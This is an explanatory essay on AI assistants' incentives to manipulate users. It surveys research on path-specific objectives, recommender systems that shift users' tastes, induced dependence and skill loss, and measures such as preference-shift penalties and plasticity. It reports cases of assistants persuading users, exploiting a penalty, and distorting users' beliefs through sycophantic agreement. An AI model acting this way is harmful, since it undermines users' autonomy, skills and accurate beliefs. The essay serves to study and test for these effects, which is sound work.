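The agent in the last row sometimes barges by accident. Its next decision starts from the person's new position, so it then takes the short way. Farquhar and colleagues think this is often what a designer would want, because the agent adapts to a change it had no reason to cause. An agent that ignored the accident would lose 11 points for barging and still go the long way.

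The accidents do raise the clumsy agent's reward above the careful one's, though. The gap between 1.43 and 0.9 implies that the clumsy agent barged in about one run in twenty. A company that chose between trained agents by their ordinary reward would pick the clumsy one, and so favour the behaviour that the objective was meant to discourage.

### Recommendations and drifting tastes

For their larger experiment, Farquhar and colleagues reused a simulated recommender system from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020). Their version has 10 types of user and 10 types of article. At each step, a small neural network receives a sample of users, picks an article type for each, and gets a reward of 1 for every click. Users who click become more loyal and visit more often. By assumption, users also become more interested in whatever they see.

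Training a network only to predict the current click gives it no incentive to shape users' tastes. The incentive comes from an outer layer of training, in which many networks run in parallel and the best performers periodically replace the worst. A network that happens to make its users more predictable performs better, so the outer layer copies it. Krueger and colleagues found that adding this outer layer made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further.

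Farquhar and colleagues used the path-specific score at this selection step. They tried a policy baseline, a state baseline and a fixed state, each over 2,000 training steps and 100 random seeds. All three slowed the drift in users' tastes by similar amounts, though the policy baseline did slightly better. The recommendations stayed about as accurate. Loyalty changed about as much as before, which was intended because the designers had treated it as robust. The extra calculations added less than 15% to the training time.

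They compared these methods with context-swapping, which moves each network to a different group of users at every step. Context-swapping seemed to reduce drift more at first, because the constant moves slowed learning. But the variety of users also made the networks more accurate, and an accurate network shows people the same favourite topics more often, so drift eventually increased. Krueger and colleagues had also found that context-swapping worked in very simple tests but not in content recommendation.

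None of the methods stopped the drift, which even random articles cause in this simulation.

Neither experiment tested an assistant that maximizes option value. The recommender's reward is a count of clicks, which a designer can calculate directly from the users' tastes and the articles they see. Effective empowerment depends on a whole distribution of choices, and freezing only part of its formula can increase the reward for persuasion. An experiment with clicks can't reveal that mistake. The designers also had direct access to the simulated users' tastes, whereas a real assistant would have to estimate them. The results are decent evidence that a path-specific score can weaken an incentive to change people with little loss in performance, but they don't show how well it would work for empowerment.

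Krueger and colleagues' simple tests suggest how to check this. Each test gives a learner two ways to improve its score, one intended and one not, in a setting so small that any capable learner should find both. The three doors would work well as such a test. Under the ordinary score, the assistant could earn 0.922 bits by opening Third, or 1 bit by persuading the person to choose evenly between Left and Right. The tester would first train an assistant on the ordinary score and check that it learns to persuade. If it doesn't, the training is too weak for the assistant to find the incentive, and good behaviour from a path-specific assistant would be little evidence that the path-specific objective works.

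### Influence without an incentive

Users' tastes in the recommender simulation lack the stability that a path-specific objective relies on. Farquhar and colleagues compare a manipulable but stable state to a puzzle box, which opens if you press the right spots but stays shut if you fumble with it or even use it as a mallet. A path-specific objective removes the agent's reason to manipulate the state deliberately, but the agent can still change an unstable state by accident.

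They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think for themselves while others try to influence them from many directions. One example can show that a state is unstable, but proving that it is stable is much harder, because some untested behaviour might still do harm. For example, the articles someone finds most interesting, given their current beliefs, might also radicalize them. A recommender that simply picked those articles would then radicalize this person without gaining anything from the change.

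Everitt and colleagues note that the instrumental control incentive leaves out such side effects. In their 2024 work on changing reward functions, Carroll and colleagues chose a broader definition of influence incentives that includes them, because they didn't want to assume that side effects are usually more innocent than deliberate influence.

Carey treats the two separately and defines an impact incentive, which covers influence whether or not the agent gains by it. An agent has an impact incentive on a variable $W$ if every optimal policy $\pi^*$ moves $W$ far enough from where a baseline policy $\pi'$ would leave it:

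$$\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(W_{\pi^*},\,W_{\pi'})\big] > c.$$

Here $\delta$ measures distance and $c$ is a threshold. A diagram with a single decision admits an impact incentive on $W$ if both $W$ and the utility are downstream of the decision. Unlike an instrumental control incentive, an impact incentive doesn't require a path from $W$ to the utility.

In the earlier case where a look behind Third changes the person's weights from 8:1:1 to 8:1:0, every optimal policy under the path-specific score opens Third and so causes this change. With all three doors open, the person's probability of choosing Third falls from 0.1 to 0, and the other two doors gain that 0.1 between them. If $\delta$ measures how much probability moves between doors, there is an impact incentive on the weights for any threshold below 0.1. There is no instrumental control incentive, because the score still uses the old weights.

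An assistant can also influence someone when neither incentive is present. If opening Third doesn't affect the person's weights, the assistant is also indifferent to persuading them, as in the original example. One optimal policy persuades the person and another doesn't. Carey's condition therefore fails, because it requires the effect under every optimal policy. The assistant might still persuade the person, depending on which policy it learns.

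Whether an effect counts as a side effect can also depend on which parts of a system the modeller treats as the agent. Carey considers a learning system that estimates the long-run reward of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. If the whole system is the agent, it can have an instrumental control incentive on the future state of the world, but if the agent is only the part that picks the action, the same effect on the world is a side effect. The physical system is the same either way, so a tester shouldn't assume that an effect is harmless because it is labelled a side effect in the diagram.

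Carey recommends a path-specific objective when the designer wants to prevent deliberate manipulation but is happy for people to discover new interests, and a penalty on impact when the designer knows how the variable should behave and wants the system to protect it from everyone's influence. For example, a recommender could have a reason to suppress posts from political groups that are trying to radicalize its users.

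Impact can also be easier to measure than a path-specific effect. Carey points out that a penalty can compare the distribution of opinions under the system's policy with the distribution under the baseline. Two ordinary trials provide both distributions, so nobody has to know what opinions a particular person would otherwise have held. But changes in opposite directions can cancel out, as they can in a check of users' average preferences.

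### A person who forgets how to open doors

Side effects can also take away a person's options without changing what they want. Suppose all three doors swing shut every night. The person can open Left and Right but needs the assistant to open Third. If the assistant does nothing, the person opens two doors each morning and has 0.503 bits of effective empowerment. If the assistant opens all three, the person has 0.922 bits.

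After months of finding every door open, the person forgets how the latches work. They still have 0.922 bits of empowerment when the assistant is there, but on a day without it, they can't open any door and have 0 bits.

If the designer treats skill as delicate and uses a model of the person as they were on the first day, the person in the model can always open Left and Right. The score therefore stays at 0.922 bits for days with the assistant and 0.503 bits for days without it, even as the real person loses skill.

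The assistant could prevent this by opening only Third and leaving the other two doors to the person. If it is away one day in ten, the averages in bits are:

| What the assistant opens | Score with the fixed model | What the person has after some months |
|---|---|---|
| All three doors | 0.880 | 0.830 |
| Only Third | 0.880 | 0.880 |

If the assistant opens only Third, the person loses nothing and stays in practice, but the fixed model gives this habit the same score as opening all three latches. If the person occasionally fails to open a latch, opening all three scores slightly higher. Every optimal policy then reduces the person's skill, so there is an impact incentive on that skill.

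Refreshing the model makes the assistant look more useful as the person becomes more dependent on it. At the start, the assistant adds 0.419 bits over doing nothing by opening all three doors. Once the person has forgotten how to open doors, doing nothing leaves them with 0 bits, so the same help adds 0.922 bits. A company that measured its product's value this way would record more than twice the value after its customers had lost the skill.

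If the designer treats skill as robust and the assistant plans months ahead, the days alone count against it, and it opens only Third. An assistant that plans only a week ahead would have little reason to open only Third, because the skill takes longer than a week to fade.

A tester can detect the loss by taking the assistant away, since measuring people only while they have help would miss it. In a simulator, the tester can run the person alone for a day after some months of help, then compare their option value with that of a copy who never had an assistant. With real people, the tester could arrange short breaks from the assistant and record what they can still do.

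Losing a skill doesn't always matter. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. In its framework, losing a skill disempowers people only if they need it to perceive the world accurately, to judge by their own values or to act on those values. The person with the doors may be no worse off while the assistant is reliable. A tester therefore needs to know how often the assistant will be unavailable and what the person couldn't do then.

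### Penalizing a shift in preferences

A tester can also estimate how an assistant would change people's preferences before anyone uses it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, do this with records of past recommendations and clicks. They train a neural network to estimate a user's tastes at each step and check the estimates by using them to predict what the user chooses next. The prediction requires an assumption about how tastes lead to choices. The network can then simulate how the same users would change under a new recommender.

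To judge the changes, they choose some "safe shifts", which are ways for tastes to develop that they trust not to be especially harmful. One candidate is for tastes to stay as they were at the start. Another is for them to develop as they would with random recommendations. The distance between the predicted tastes and the safe ones is

$$D=\sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[x_t\cdot u_t - x_t\cdot u_t^{\text{safe}}\big],$$

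where $x_t$ describes the item the user picks, $u_t$ describes their tastes under the recommender, and the product of the two is the item's value to the user. The distance is therefore large if people enjoy what they get mainly because the recommender has changed them.

In a simulation, the learned model predicted changes in taste almost as well as a model that knew the true dynamics. A recommender trained for long-term engagement pushed everyone's tastes towards the same point, and one that looked only a step ahead did so less strongly. On the researchers' metric, the long-term recommender did 35% worse than the short-term one, which did 40% worse than a recommender trained with a penalty on shifts. Like other learned models, this one may predict poorly if a new recommender leads users into situations that the old data don't cover. The method can also penalize harmless changes, because no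 list of safe shifts is complete.

We can adapt the same idea to the doors by defining the shift as the person's effective empowerment with their actual weights minus their effective empowerment with their default weights, with the same doors open in both cases.

| Assistant's action | Ordinary score | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| Persuade the person to choose evenly | 1 | 0.497 |
| Open Third | 0.922 | 0 |
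| Open Third and persuade | 1.585 | 0.663 |

Suppose the designer subtracts $\lambda$ times the shift from the ordinary score. Opening Third beats persuasion alone once $\lambda$ is above about 0.16, but doing both remains best until $\lambda$ reaches 1. At $\lambda = 1$, the actual weights cancel out, leaving the path-specific score. In the recommender version, the weights don't cancel completely, because users' actual tastes still determine which items they pick.

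If $\lambda$ is above 1, the assistant can score higher by persuading the person in a way that lowers their effective empowerment. With $\lambda = 2$, for example, it can open Third and persuade the person always to go Left. Their actual effective empowerment is then 0 and the shift is −0.922, so the total is 1.844 bits, twice what the assistant gets for opening the door alone. To avoid this, the designer should penalize the absolute value of the shift.

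Combining the path-specific score with a small penalty of this kind discourages needless influence without preventing useful help. With $\lambda = 0.05$, opening Third still scores 0.922 bits, but opening it and persuading the person scores 0.889, so the assistant is no longer indifferent between the two. If a look behind Third would put the person off it, opening the door scores 0.901, still far more than the 0.503 for doing nothing.

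Like other penalties on change, this one gives the assistant some incentive to resist change, but the incentive is weak if $\lambda$ is small. A tester can avoid this incentive during training by leaving the penalty out of the objective and measuring the shift only in finished assistants. This works less well if the company trains many versions and keeps the one with the smallest shift, because that selection acts like a penalty.

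The penalty doesn't cover the forgotten latches, because the person's preferences haven't changed. A tester needs a separate measure for each part of the person that matters.

### How strongly the assistant moves the person

Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, propose a more general measure. An agent's plasticity is how much its observations influence its later actions, in bits. It uses directed information, which counts influence only from earlier events to later ones. If each observation comes just before an action, this is

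$$I(O_{1:n}\to A_{1:n})=\sum_{i=1}^{n} I(O_{1:i};\,A_i\mid A_{1:i-1}).$$

Each term measures how much the observations so far reveal about the next action, beyond what the earlier actions reveal. The full definition allows any two stretches of time and takes the largest value over the set of environments the researcher chooses.

Abel and colleagues prove that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment when both are measured over the same periods. They illustrate this with two poker players, Alice and Bob, who each observe only what the other does. If Alice has more chips, she can place more kinds of bet, which gives her more ways to influence Bob. Her empowerment equals his plasticity. Therefore, if a person observes only an assistant, the person's plasticity measures the assistant's power over them.

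The paper also proves that an agent's plasticity and empowerment over the same pair of time intervals can't add up to more than a limit set by the lengths of the intervals and the number of possible actions and observations. In one example, a mouse lives in a row of rooms, each with a lever and a light. At one end, the light changes at random and the lever does nothing, so the mouse can learn from the light but can't control it. At the other end, the lever controls the light completely, so the mouse learns nothing new from it. In the rooms between, the mouse has some control over the light and can learn something from it.

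A person with no plasticity would be unable to learn anything, so a tester shouldn't aim for that. Abel and colleagues suggest balancing plasticity and empowerment, and they note that an agent can be highly plastic at one time and highly empowered at another.

In the doors example, a tester could leave only Left and Right open and flip a coin each day to decide whether the assistant persuades the person to choose evenly between them. The person goes Left half the time on days with persuasion and eight times out of nine on other days, so the assistant's behaviour shares 0.136 bits of information with the person's choice. If the coin instead decides whether the assistant opens Third, they share 0.052 bits, because people also respond to a new option. Plasticity measured through actions therefore includes the effects of help as well as influence.

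Abel and colleagues suggest a variant that replaces the agent's actions with its internal state. This separates the two cases, at least in the example. The coin flip for persuasion determines the person's weights, so it shares 1 bit with them. The coin flip for opening Third shares 0 bits, assuming the open door doesn't change what the person wants. But the variant doesn't measure the size of a change. If the tester could observe the weights exactly, persuasion that moved them from 8:1 to 7.9:1 would still score 1 bit, so the tester also needs a measure of distance.

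The coin is necessary because plasticity is always zero in a deterministic environment. Suppose an assistant gives everyone the same persuasive speech every day, and nothing else varies. The person never observes anything different, so the measure is 0 bits even if the speech changes their mind completely. A tester has to vary what the assistant does for this measure to detect its effect. Estimating the measure is also hard outside small examples, and Abel and colleagues leave efficient estimators to future work.

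### Evidence from real conversations

Sharma and colleagues looked for signs of disempowerment in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from 12 to 19 December 2025. They define a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't match their values. A transcript rarely shows someone's real values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for each kind of disempowerment.

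One language model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a more capable model rated the severity of any problem in the rest, from "none" to "severe". Over 95% of the second model's ratings were within one level of a human's. The filter kept almost 90% of the conversations with a moderate or severe problem. The researchers then grouped machine-written descriptions of the conversations to study patterns without reading the transcripts.

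Severe problems were rare. The most common was a severe potential to distort someone's beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Severe potential to distort value judgments and severe potential to distort actions were rarer, but each appeared in more than 1 conversation in 10,000. The rate of moderate or severe potential of any kind varied by topic, from about 8% for relationships and lifestyle and about 5% for health to below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of use.

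The transcripts also contained signs that harm had already happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and in 0.018%, they seemed to have acted against their own values. For example, some people sent a partner or relative messages that the assistant had written, and immediately regretted it. These figures are probably too low, because someone who regrets following advice may never return to say so.

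Some people also came to depend on the assistant. In the most serious cases, they asked it whether to eat or shower first and became distressed about message limits. Sharma and colleagues treat such reliance as a factor that may make disempowerment more likely, not as disempowerment itself. Potential harm and signs of actual harm were both more common where reliance was greater. The study can't measure lost skills of the kind in the doors example, because a single conversation can't show whether someone used to manage without help.

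A separate sample of over 500,000 user-rated conversations shows why satisfaction is a poor test of safety. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Ratings were also above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had acted against their values, probably because the signs of this often included regret. People seem to notice some kinds of harm, but not that they have come to believe something false.

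In this rated sample, moderate and severe problems became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues couldn't identify the cause. The assistants had changed, but the people who left ratings, or what they were willing to discuss, may have changed too.

The study is relevant to stability because it shows that some harmful influence requires little pressure. The assistant most often distorted beliefs by agreeing enthusiastically with what the user already suspected, and users often asked for this agreement and built on it. An assistant could do this without trying to change anyone. The large differences between areas also fit Farquhar and colleagues' view that stability is a matter of degree. An assistant that writes code may need much less protection against side effects than one that discusses relationships.

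But the study doesn't measure stability directly, because stability concerns what happens when an assistant has no incentive to influence people. Companies partly train assistants like Claude on human ratings, so training may have rewarded agreeing with users. Sharma and colleagues tested one model that Anthropic uses to score responses in training. Selecting the responses it preferred didn't change the rate of disempowering answers much. This is some evidence against a strong incentive, but it comes from 360 artificial prompts and a noisy grader. The study also has no comparison group, so it can't show what the same people would have believed without the assistant.

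A randomized trial could separate these effects. Researchers would give one group an assistant trained on the ordinary objective, a second group an assistant trained on the path-specific objective, and a third group no assistant. They would measure everyone's preferences, beliefs and skills, including what people could do without an assistant, at the start and again some months later. The difference between the two groups with assistants would show how much influence the path-specific objective had removed. Any remaining difference between the path-specific group and the group without an assistant would come from side effects, and whether those were harmful would show how stable people are in practice.
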